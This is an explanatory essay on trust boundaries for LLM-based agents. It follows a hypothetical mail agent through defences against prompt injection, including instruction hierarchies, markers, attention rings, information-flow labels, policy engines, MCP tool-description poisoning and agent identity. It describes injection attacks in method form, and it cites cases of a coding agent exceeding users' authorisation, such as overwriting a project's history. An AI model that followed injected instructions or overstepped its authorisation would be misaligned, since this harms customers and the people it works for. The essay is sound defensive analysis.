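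David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what it can do and avoid using one where they cannot accept the remaining risk. The Infosecurity Magazine article drew a similar conclusion. Both arguments concern current models. David C hedges his argument with phrases such as "very possible", and a model built differently could weaken it.

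A parameterised query prevents the database from executing a surname as SQL, but it does not check whether the person searching is allowed to see the result. The mail agent could send correctly parameterised queries to the customer records and still fetch a customer's file for a stranger. Both the web application and the agent therefore need a separate privilege check.

### Training models to rank their instructions

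One reply to the argument is that developers can teach a model which sources to obey. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which involves ranking the sources in a context window and training models to follow that ranking. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the version OpenAI now uses, in which system messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results.

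They define the ranking precisely. Start with $\mathcal{B}_0$, the set of all possible responses, and go through the sources from highest to lowest. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that source $i$'s instructions allow, then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

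Each source can narrow the choices that higher sources leave open, but the model ignores a source that contradicts a higher one. If the mail agent's employees require replies in English and an incoming e-mail demands one in French, the agent replies in English.

To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini simple tasks that an ordinary program could mark, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model with no safety training kept trying to make it fail. The researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model can otherwise score well by refusing everything. The training helped the model withstand a larger share of attacks from human testers who adapted to it, though some attacks still worked.

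The hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, which is not quite the same as separating instructions from data. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats these as related but distinct properties. Suppose the mail agent's standing instructions tell it to answer enquiries helpfully but don't address other customers' details. A stranger's request for those details then contradicts no instruction, so the hierarchy's rule, read literally, would allow it. The firm can prohibit only the requests it has thought of. In practice, the training also teaches models to ignore commands in tool results, so a trained model may well do better than the literal rule.

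*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the instruction hierarchy to "no write up", an access-control rule that stops a lower-level source from altering anything at a higher level. The policies are similar, but an operating system enforces its rule with code that refuses the operation, while a model has to apply the rule to text that may be written to make it do otherwise. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which also describes the hierarchy as a control boundary, reports that recent evaluations found it brittle. The ranking would count as a boundary only if it held whatever the lower-ranked text contained, and a high success rate does not establish that.

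### Marking untrusted text

Another approach is to show the model which text came from outside, most simply by putting markers around it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes spotlighting as transforming untrusted content so that it cannot pass as an authoritative instruction. StruQ uses software to put instructions and data into separate channels, together with a model trained to follow only the instruction channel.

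*LTBD* (2026) explicitly frames its task as modelling a trust boundary. Its method places one pair of special markers around the trusted instruction and another around the untrusted data. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent these markers. The aim is for the model to treat text inside the second pair as "data rather than authority", even if it looks like an instruction.

A marker makes a boundary only if an attacker cannot forge it and the model cannot follow instructions inside it. Ordinary software can do a lot to prevent forgery, for example by changing the markers unpredictably from one request to the next, but whether instructions inside the markers are followed still depends on the model. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) makes this point about StruQ, whose structure works only to the extent that the model adheres to it,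 and a model without the special training may not.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that markers and role labels are useful engineering but do not create a hard boundary. It says a mature solution would let a model read untrusted content for information while preventing that content from changing the model's goals, permissions or rules for using tools. The mail agent's model could then learn from an e-mail which product has broken, but the e-mail could not determine whose record the model looks up.

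### Separating the sources inside the model

Zhang and colleagues go further and change the attention formula. The surrounding software gives each token a number, which they call a ring, according to its source. Ring 0 holds the operator's instructions, ring 1 the model's own earlier output, ring 2 the user's input and other permitted content, and ring 3 untrusted material from outside. The model then adds a term to each attention score:

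$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

The extra term depends only on the rings of the two tokens. It starts at zero except where the model's own output or the user's text would attend to a token in ring 3. There it starts as a large negative number, which gives the ring 3 token almost no weight. Training then adjusts the term. An attacker who writes the text of an e-mail cannot choose its ring, because the software assigns the ring before the model reads anything.

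This is the most serious of the three replies because the formula now has a term for the source, which directly challenges the second premise. When Zhang and colleagues switched that term off in a trained model, the model's resistance largely collapsed, so the resistance clearly depended on it. Their description of the result as an architectural guarantee is too strong, because "almost no weight" is still some weight, and attacks designed with full knowledge of the model still succeeded about 1.5% of the time.

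The larger difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the method suppresses everything in ring 3, including text the model needs. An e-mail to the mail agent is untrusted, but the agent has to answer it. If the firm puts the e-mail in ring 3, the model can barely read it, and moving it to ring 2 makes it readable but removes the protection. In the researchers' training data, and in the held-out test drawn from the same source, the ordinary text was in ring 2 and only the injected instruction was in ring 3. A firm could label e-mails this way only if it already knew which sentences were attacks.

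The researchers suggest using finer rings, or combining moderate suppression with a detector that flags suspicious passages. A detector that judges the wording would bring back the problem of persuasion. To count as a boundary, the design would have to let facts from ring 3 through while preventing ring 3 from influencing what the model tries to do.

### Guardrails, sandboxes and system prompts

Several other measures can look like boundaries on a diagram. The mail agent shows how they differ once its model has decided to follow a stranger's request for another customer's record:

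| Measure | Example | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions forbid disclosing customers' details | The model has already disregarded them |
| Guardrail | A classifier scans each reply for personal details | It may catch the reply or miss it |
| Sandbox | The model's process cannot open other files on the server | The record still goes out, because search and mail are permitted |
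| Enforcement point | The search returns only the file of the verified sender | The other customer's record never reaches the model |

A system prompt is the text a developer puts at the start of the context window to set the model's role and rules. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the line between this text and untrusted input as the application's trust boundary, which the model is supposed to respect. Shostack + Friends note that people use "boundary" for a location, for the policy that should hold there, and for the technical system that enforces the policy. A system prompt supplies the policy but not the system to enforce it.

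Guardrails are filters, classifiers and trained habits that make bad behaviour less likely without ruling it out. Brauchler argues that because they are statistical, they offer no hard guarantee and belong behind firmer controls as an extra layer. He asks his audience to imagine that engineers in 1991 had invented the web application firewall, a filter for suspicious traffic, and relied on it as the web grew. The websites behind it would have remained vulnerable. He also cites cases in which an AI system exposed administrators' passwords or let an attacker run code. These cases show that guardrails have failed, but not that every guardrail "can and will be bypassed", as he claims.

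The stronger claim has some theoretical support. NIST, the American standards institute, announced in June 2026 that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. His proof extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems. It shows that a successful prompt exists but not how to find one, so a guardrail may still make attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile. The result also doesn't seem to undermine checks that ignore wording, such as limiting a search to one customer's file.

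Unlike a guardrail, a sandbox can be a trust boundary, because it confines a program to certain resources whatever the program tries to do. Microsoft includes one kind, the AppContainer sandbox, among the boundaries it defends in Windows. But a sandbox doesn't block the harmful request to the mail agent, because the customer records and outgoing mail are both inside the sandbox, where the model is allowed to use them.

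Microsoft's criteria for fixing Windows flaws also provide a practical test of what counts as a boundary. The company intends to fix any sufficiently severe flaw that lets someone break through a security boundary. By default, it makes no such promise for "defense-in-depth" features, which help but have known limits. Data Execution Prevention, which stops a processor from running code from memory meant for data, is one of these features, so even a mechanism that labels data as data need not count as a boundary. User Account Control, which asks for consent before system-wide changes, is another. According to Shostack + Friends, Microsoft stopped treating it as a boundary before it shipped, after an internal team showed that it was indefensible, though it remained useful.

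Shostack dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only once a company has committed to defending it. He would prefer that a company commit to defending any boundary it draws, and publicly withdraw the commitment if the boundary proves ineffective. A firm that drew a boundary through its mail agent's context window would struggle to keep that commitment. It could retrain the model or add a filter after each successful e-mail attack, but it could not show that a differently worded attack would fail.

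## Where to draw the boundaries inside one agent

A firm that can't rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart has to put its checks in the ordinary software around the model. It can check what the agent fetches, what the model writes, or each tool call before it runs. It can also confine the whole program, or ask a person to approve what the agent is about to do. Each of these stops some attacks on the mail agent but not others.

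### At retrieval

*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, a September 2026 Help Net Security article, describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS. They advise companies to use their existing access rules to limit each query to what the user has permission to see, and to filter the results before they reach the context window. An agent shouldn't be able to fetch a record that its user can't open through the normal application.

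When a customer writes to the mail agent, the software around the model could look up that customer's account number and add it to every search. The model could then search for "the latest invoice" but could not specify another account. Brauchler calls this trust binding and advises keeping the mechanism out of the context window. If the model filled in the account number itself, text in an e-mail could cause it to fill in a different one. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), compares the missing check to an old flaw in web applications, in which a visitor changes a number in a request and receives someone else's document.

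The check depends on knowing who the customer is, and an e-mail's sender address is easy to forge. So the firm might ask customers to log in before the agent discusses their accounts.

Limiting the search gives less protection when the user is an employee. Suppose the firm also lets an employee who handles complaints use the agent. She can open every customer's file, so the agent can fetch every file when it works for her. If she asks it to read a stranger's e-mail, the text may influence the searches it makes with her permissions.

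### Around the model

Another option is to distrust the model's output. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an "untrusted code generator", whose output other software must validate before anything runs. For the mail agent, that software would check that an account number is a number, that a reply has one recipient, and that the text contains no code that might run when someone opens it. This addresses improper output handling, one of the risks that all three methods missed in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' comparison.

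Format validation doesn't stop a stranger from getting another customer's details by asking for them, because the model's search and the reply both have the right format. This validation checks whether the receiving program can interpret a request, and it usually can even when the request is harmful.

Dehghantanha also places the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine the system's security. This is hard to reconcile with distrusting the model's output. If ordinary software checks every request, a hijacked model can still give customers bad answers, but it can't exceed the permissions the software enforces, so the secrecy of the firm's records would depend much less on the model.

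### At the tool call

A policy engine is a program that compares a proposed action with written rules. Under a default-deny policy, it refuses every action that no rule permits, so an agent cannot use a new tool until someone writes a rule for it. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control" and call default-deny at the tool call the most critical design pattern for securing agents. They suggest two existing policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, for applying it at scale.

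For mail from customers, the firm could permit only these actions:

- search the records of the verified sender's account;
- send a reply to the address that wrote in;
- save notes under that sender's account.

The stranger's e-mail now fails, however persuasive it is. The engine blocks any search of another account, and even if the model obtained a record, it could send it only to the person who wrote in. Unlike a check at retrieval, these rules also cover what the agent does with information after fetching it.

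The engine still lets the agent send the right person a reply with the wrong contents, such as a promise of a refund that the firm doesn't offer. The rules also become harder to write when the agent works for employees, who may have good reasons to look up any customer and write to any supplier. A rule that lets an employee's agent write to any supplier still applies when the model has just followed instructions in an e-mail.

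### Around the runtime

A sandbox doesn't stop the stranger's request, since the agent is allowed to search and send mail inside it. It would help, though, against a malicious file that exploited a flaw in the agent's attachment converter to run code on the firm's server. Such flaws are not rare in this kind of software. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 of them in 11 agent frameworks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Developers have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. For an agent whose main purpose is to send messages to other people, most of the risk comes from actions that need this access, which a sandbox can't isolate.

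### Whether the boundaries move

Some writers doubt that anyone can fix an agent's trust boundaries in advance. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, argue that the boundaries are "dynamic and defined by the LLM's behavior at runtime". A single message might lead a model to read a file, query a database and send the results to another server. Each action crosses a different boundary, and the model's output determines which ones are crossed.

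This shows that the boundaries can stay where they are even though the route changes. The mail agent's search and outgoing mail are parts of a program, and the firm can put a check in front of each without predicting which the model will use next. Leath and Huang's own work supports this reading. Their tool, TITO, scans source code without running the agent, so it could hardly find boundary crossings that existed only at run time. In a sample agent with five kinds of tool, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and four places where data crossed a trust boundary without a check. It also found nothing between the model's output and the tools to limit what the model could do. Leath and Huang claim that most of the agents they have scanned share this gap, but they give no count and are promoting TITO.

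It may be reasonable to let a mail agent search every customer's file on an employee's behalf before it opens a stranger's e-mail, but it may not be afterwards, even though nobody has changed the program. A data flow diagram can show the check in front of the search, but whether that check should allow the search depends on what the model has read so far.

### A label for everything the model has read

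Two models from the 1970s help state such a rule. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, which deals with secrecy, sensitive data should not flow to anyone without permission to receive it. Under the Biba model, which deals with integrity, or how far a system trusts its data, less trusted data should not influence an action that requires more trusted data. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that work across several queries, presents both as the basis for controlling information in agents.

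*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, one of several systems that apply information-flow control to AI agents. FIDES attaches an integrity label and a secrecy label to each piece of data. A context has the integrity of its least trusted input and the secrecy of its most secret one. FIDES permits an action only if both of the context's labels allow it.

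Suppose the context contains items $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. Let $I(x_k)$ be the integrity of item $x_k$, and let $R(x_k)$ be the set of people who may read it. The context's labels are then

$$I_{\text{context}} = \min_k I(x_k), \qquad R_{\text{context}} = \bigcap_k R(x_k)$$

The second formula keeps only the people who may read every item. If an action $a$ requires integrity $m_a$ and would reveal information to the people in $D_a$, the software permits it only when

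$$I_{\text{context}} \geq m_a \quad \text{and} \quad D_a \subseteq R_{\text{context}}$$

The labels can only become more restrictive as the model reads. Reading ten trusted documents doesn't lift the restrictions imposed by one stranger's e-mail, because the software can't determine which text influenced the model's next step. To recover its permissions, the agent has to start a new context.

Brauchler reached a similar rule from testing AI applications. He recommends trust tagging, in which developers label all the data in an application and the labels determine what a model may do after reading it. In dynamic capability shifting, the software removes tools as less trusted text arrives. His example is a model that can reboot a server, buy a product and summarise a profile. It should have fewer of these tools when working with a user's text than with a developer's, and fewer still once the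 context includes text an attacker could have written. He goes further than the basic rule and advises against letting a model exposed to untrusted data even read from sensitive resources.

### One request, step by step

An employee asks the mail agent to summarise today's mail and to tell a supplier, in a reply, that Thursday's delivery suits the firm. Three messages have arrived: a colleague's note about the highest price the firm would pay, a question from the supplier, and a stranger's e-mail with a hidden request for a customer's details.

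The firm lets the agent show the employee a summary whether or not the context is trusted, provided she may read everything in it. Following Brauchler's advice, the firm lets the agent search customer records only when the context is trusted. The agent may write to the supplier only when the context is trusted and contains nothing the supplier may not see. The firm treats mail from colleagues as trusted, and the employee's own request as both trusted and public, as Costa and colleagues do in their threat model.

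| What the agent has just read | Integrity of the context | Who may see its contents | Show a summary to the employee? | Search customer records? | Write to the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The colleague's note | Trusted | Employees | Yes | Yes | No |
| The supplier's question | Untrusted | Employees | Yes | No | No |
| The stranger's e-mail | Untrusted | Employees | Yes | No | No |

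Once the model has read the colleague's note, it can no longer send anything to the supplier, because it might repeat the firm's price limit. The supplier's question then lowers the integrity of the context, so the model can no longer search for customers. When the stranger's e-mail arrives, the model can neither look up a customer nor send anything out, so the hidden request fails even if the model tries to follow it.

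However, the agent can no longer send the reply that the employee asked for. In this case, the employee has already said what the reply should contain, so the agent can send it before opening any mail and then write the summary.

The summary still contains text from strangers. If the stranger's e-mail falsely claims that the supplier has gone out of business, the summary may repeat the claim, and the software will show it because the employee is allowed to read it. This is one reason to doubt the claim in the abstract of Brauchler's 2025 talk that its patterns "completely mitigate" injection attacks. Removing tools protects the firm from a hijacked tool call, but it doesn't make the agent's answers reliable.

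### Using an e-mail without reading it

A different order doesn't help if the employee asks the agent to reply with whichever day the supplier prefers. The agent has to get the day from the supplier's e-mail, and reading it would close outgoing mail. (It would also have to leave the colleague's note unread until later, because of the secrecy label.)

Costa and colleagues' first solution is to hide data from the main model. The software stores the e-mail in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then ask the software to send the variable's contents to the accounts department without seeing the text. The software still checks the e-mail's own labels before sending it, since hiding the e-mail from the model doesn't make it trusted or public.

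For tasks that depend on the contents, a second model reads the e-mail. This quarantined model has no tools, and the software restricts its answer to a fixed format. If the format allows only the names of the five working days, the model can return "Thursday" but cannot pass on a paragraph about customer records. In Brauchler's version, which uses a shopping assistant, one model reads reviews of raincoats and recommends a coat, and the trusted model receives only the product number.

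An attacker can still influence the answer within the format. The supplier's e-mail can make the quarantined model return the wrong day, and a planted review can make it recommend the wrong coat. The firm accepts this risk when it decides that a weekday is harmless enough to enter a trusted context. That decision is harder for a free-text description of a complaint, which could carry instructions.

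*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes software that tracks which sources have influenced a model, rather than taking every tool away from a model that reads untrusted text. In the paper's example, a model reads from a site called phony.com and then tries to write somewhere that requires the user's own level of integrity, so the software stops the program with an error. Before it reads the untrusted page, the model can use its tools normally.

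Labels also miss some leaks of secrets. If an agent sends a routine message only when a confidential file contains a certain name, an outsider who sees the message learns something about the file, even though the agent copied nothing from it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and information flow, points out that FIDES's secrecy guarantee doesn't cover leaks through the agent's choice of steps.

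### When the user wants the agent to obey an e-mail

The hardest requests are those that ask the agent to follow instructions in an e-mail. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether one fixed series of tool calls, with one final response, would work whatever the data contained. Forwarding the supplier's latest e-mail to accounts is a task where it would. In their example of the other kind, the user asks the agent to complete today's entries on a to-do list, and the agent has to read the entries to find out which tools to use.

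For the mail agent, the equivalent would be "do what the supplier asks in this morning's e-mail". That e-mail could be a request from the supplier to confirm an order for 20 boxes, or a request from somebody who has broken into the supplier's mailbox to confirm an order for 2,000. Both would come from the same address, carry the same labels and call for the same tool, so a rule based only on the labels and the tool must treat them alike. If it blocks both, the agent can't do what the employee wants, and if it permits both, the firm may receive 2,000 boxes.

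The employee can't solve this by declaring the e-mail trusted, because that would raise the integrity of every sentence in it, including any she hasn't noticed. She wanted to give the supplier some authority over the agent but didn't say how much.

The software therefore needs information that the labels don't contain. The firm could set a limit of 100 boxes, or let the supplier's messages affect delivery dates but not payments. These rules narrow the problem, although a false order for 90 boxes would still pass.

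Anthropic met the same difficulty when it built a classifier to decide which of its coding agent's actions to block. It tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded a user's authorisation, and 17% got through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user's consent covered the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program, which the classifier treated as permission to overwrite the project's history. The sample is small, but it suggests that using a second model is not an easy way to determine how much authority a user meant to give.

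### Whether a signature makes a message safe

If the firm worries that someone else wrote the supplier's e-mail, it might ask for proof of who sent it. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, make such proof part of every step an agent takes. They identify four boundaries, listed here with their rough equivalents in the mail agent: prompts (the employees' instructions), tools (the search and outgoing mail), data (the inbox and customer records) and context (the saved notes).

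Each time one component calls another, it signs the request with a secret key:

$$\text{MAC} = \text{Sign}(K, \text{Args} \,\|\, \text{Policy})$$

Here $K$ is the key, Args is the content of the request, and Policy identifies the rules that apply to it. The double bar means the software joins the two before signing. The receiving component has its own enforcement point, which checks the signature, confirms that nobody has substituted another policy, and then applies the rules. When several policies apply, an action has to satisfy all of them. A component can also sign a statement that it has finished a step. A firm could use this, for example, to block the export of data until another program has removed the names.

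The signatures help against someone who alters a request on its way to a tool or impersonates another component, but they don't show that the content is safe. A stranger can sign a malicious e-mail with their own genuine key, and a thief who controls the supplier's mailbox may be able to sign as the supplier. A hijacked model inside the agent also signs its requests just as it did before.

In Rajagopalan and Rao's example, a poisoned document causes a model to request a file of passwords. The request carries a valid signature because the real model made it. The signature can help establish where the request came from, but the enforcement point refuses the request only because a rule forbids files with "credential" in their names. That rule works because no legitimate task in the example needs such a file. But the mail agent needs customer records every day, so the firm would have to write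 a rule about whose record the agent may fetch for whom.

This makes it hard to accept their claim that an attack would require breaking cryptography, "not crafting clever prompts". They report that in 174 tests they designed themselves, based on 11 kinds of attack, their system stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate action. But by their own classification, cryptography stops only one of the 11, an attack on login sessions, and written policies stop the other ten. The results therefore depend mainly on whether the firm using the system has written the right rules. The company's sample base policy permits all tools and then lists forbidden resources, and a missing policy adds no restrictions, so a firm that forgot to restrict outgoing mail would leave it open. Default-deny is meant to prevent this.

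The four boundaries still make a good checklist. Without it, for instance, the mail agent's designers could easily forget to protect the saved notes. Rajagopalan and Rao argue that the list is complete because every operation that reaches a resource crosses at least one of the four. Even if the list is complete, a check at every boundary can approve a harmful request that satisfies all the rules.

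### When a person has to approve

An employee can judge whether an action makes sense, which labels and signatures can't show. For example, she may question an order for 2,000 boxes because she knows the firm never buys more than 50. When she approves an action, she in effect raises the integrity of that action without declaring the whole e-mail trusted. Her review works as a boundary only if the software can't continue without her approval and she can recognise requests she should refuse.

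By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before every file change and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's earlier engineering article, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and an attentive reviewer would have accepted those too, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

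In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated classifier. This guardrail blocked 89% of the same commands, so a firm that uses it in place of a tired human reviewer would let through fewer attacks, but still some.

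Users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. On a data flow diagram, the approval step would look the same for these users as for everyone else.

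Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan covers more work and gives the user something to have an opinion about. Users probably rejected some plans because they preferred a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would spot an attack in a plan.

The mail agent's firm could easily create the same habit by asking an employee to approve every reply. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend sending high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. AWS advises companies to require approval for actions they can't reverse. For this firm, these might include a first message to a new address, a change to a supplier's bank details or an unusually large order.

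The employee also needs to see what the agent will actually do. In Brauchler's example, a user agrees to accept a friend request, but the model calls a tool that transfers money. The software should therefore build the approval screen from the tool call, not from the model's description. For an outgoing e-mail, the screen could show the full text, the exact address and the names of any customers whose records the model has read.

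Costa and colleagues warn that approval prompts can also lead to social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a person into helping. The false order might arrive with a note saying that the supplier is closing for the summer and every customer is stocking up. The employee would see the correct number of boxes on the screen and have a plausible reason to approve the order, unless she called the supplier on a number she already had.

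## Boundaries between agents, tools, memory and organisations

Checks around a single agent are harder to place when the agent acts for someone else, uses tools that another company wrote, or works from text saved by an earlier session or another agent. Most of these cases involve a form of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs) that could write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The operating system checked the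 request and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the user's permissions for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it had no way to specify which set applied when it opened a file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no capability for the billing file could not direct output there.

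This solution only partly suits the mail agent. A capability for one customer's file is enough when that customer writes in, much as with Brauchler's trust binding, but an agent working for the employee who handles complaints needs many files. The compiler could follow a fixed rule about whose authority to use for each file, but the model has to infer this from text that a stranger may have written.

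### An agent that logs in as an employee

The quickest way to let the mail agent work for this employee is to give it her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its identity specialists, says such sharing is common. It also warns against running an agent on an employee's computer under her own account.

With her password, the agent can do everything she can, including things unrelated to complaints, and the firm's logs attribute all of it to her. If a customer's file goes to a stranger, the log shows that she opened it. She may truthfully deny this, but a colleague who leaked a file on purpose could blame his agent in the same words. STRIDE's term for this is repudiation. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) puts it first among the eight problems it takes from *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body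 for online identity. The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity* reports another, that current systems can't track an agent that alternates between working for a user and working on its own. The mail agent would alternate like this every day if it answered routine mail overnight and helped employees during office hours.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe an alternative that relies mostly on existing standards. For the mail agent, it would work roughly as follows:

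1. The firm gives the agent its own identifier and a credential to prove it. The credential expires soon, and software renews it automatically.
2. The employee logs in to an authorisation server, which issues permissions, and approves the access the agent has requested. The agent never sees her password.
3. The server issues an access token, a record that names the agent, the employee it acts for and what it may do.
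4. The customer database checks the token before it allows a search.
5. The log records the agent, the employee, the action and the decision.

The surrounding software keeps credentials and tokens away from the language model, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend that the programs behind a tool use transaction tokens, each tied to a single operation, so that a thief who found one in a log could not reuse it for a larger payment.

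How much this helps depends on how narrowly the employee delegates her permissions:

| Arrangement | What a stranger's e-mail could make the agent fetch | Whom the log names | What a thief could do with the credential or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses her password | Any customer's file | The employee | Anything she can do, until she changes it |
| The agent has its own identity and all her permissions | Any customer's file | The agent, acting for the employee | Anything she can do, until it expires |
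| The agent has its own identity and may read one file for ten minutes | That file | The agent, acting for the employee | Read that file, for ten minutes at most |

A separate identity mainly helps the firm investigate afterwards. The narrow permission protects the other customers, but somebody has to work out what it should cover. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to have a planning step that turns its task into a list of permissions, but their specification doesn't cover the method. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a firm can establish "least privilege", the fewest permissions a task requires, when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do. If the employee asks about one complaint, ordinary software can look up the account. If she asks the agent to sort out whatever has arrived,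 nobody knows which files it needs until it has read the mail, and by then a stranger's message may be influencing its plan.

The employee's consent also has to reach the authorisation server. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the server request it from her separately, for example through a notification on her phone, rather than accept a click in the agent's own window. This prevents a hijacked agent from faking her consent, but she may still approve requests out of habit. NIST warns that an agent allowed to ask users for missing information might ask for their passwords.

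### How much of the identity work is still in draft

A firm can already build much of this for its own systems. The OAuth 2.0 standard supports delegation by letting people give one application limited access to their account in another, and SPIFFE gives programs identities and short-lived credentials. Both are widely used, but the guidance on combining them for agents is less mature.

Kasselman and colleagues' document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with a new one under the group's name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the proposal, but the text may still change and may never become a standard.

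Individuals have submitted other proposals. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) argues that no specification yet explains how to combine the existing mechanisms when an agent needs access to several providers. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) covers delegation through several steps and across organisations. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) describes how to narrow an agent's authority by exchanging one token for another. An expired IETF draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have identified the particular agent when asking for the user's consent.

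NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues proposed a project in February 2026 and received over 600 formal responses to their request for comments (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), still describes it as potential and invites comments. The initial work would exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. The mail agent may already be corresponding with such agents, since a supplier's e-mail could come from the supplier's own agent.

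### Tools that bring their own text

The firm owns the mail agent's customer search and outgoing mail, but it may also want tools from other companies. A common way to connect them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools.

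In MCP, the host is the application that uses the model, such as the mail agent's software. A server offers tools or data, and a client is the part of the host that manages the connection to one server. Suppose the firm adds a courier's parcel-tracking server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, the inputs it needs and a description in ordinary language. The host adds these to the context window so the model can choose which tool to use.

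The description is therefore untrusted input. The courier, or someone who has broken into its server, could add an instruction to include a customer's full record in every tracking request. The attacker wouldn't need to send an e-mail, and the instruction would be in the context window whenever the host loaded the tool. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack with a tool described as adding two numbers. The description also contained instructions to read private files and pass on their contents, which a popular coding assistant followed.

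The protocol's specification covers some of this danger. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires users to understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. Its tool safety rules treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted "unless obtained from a trusted server". However, according to the specification, the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles, so the people who build hosts must.

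The exception for trusted servers is hard to apply. The firm may trust the courier to know where a parcel is without wanting it to give the model instructions. A server can also change its descriptions after the firm has reviewed them. Asking the employee for consent doesn't solve this, because she may learn what a tool does from the same description, and some clients accept descriptions without checking them.

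The firm could write its own description of the tracking tool, or keep the version it reviewed and refuse to load a changed one. It could also require the courier to sign the description, which would show that it was authentic. But Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents of Chaos* that a signed tool may still have a malicious description. The courier could also leave the description alone and change what the tool does. Even a tool that works as described returns text from outside the firm, so the agent should trust a tracking report no more than an e-mail.

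In *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists almost forty threats, in twelve categories, to systems that use MCP. It reports that critical flaws and data leaks have already occurred.

### Notes that return without their source

Suppose a stranger e-mails to say that a supplier has changed banks, and the mail agent saves the new details as a note. Three weeks later, an employee asks the agent to prepare a payment. The software loads the note into the context window without the original e-mail, so the note looks like something the agent had established itself. A check between the two sessions would need a record of who supplied the bank details, but the agent didn't save one.

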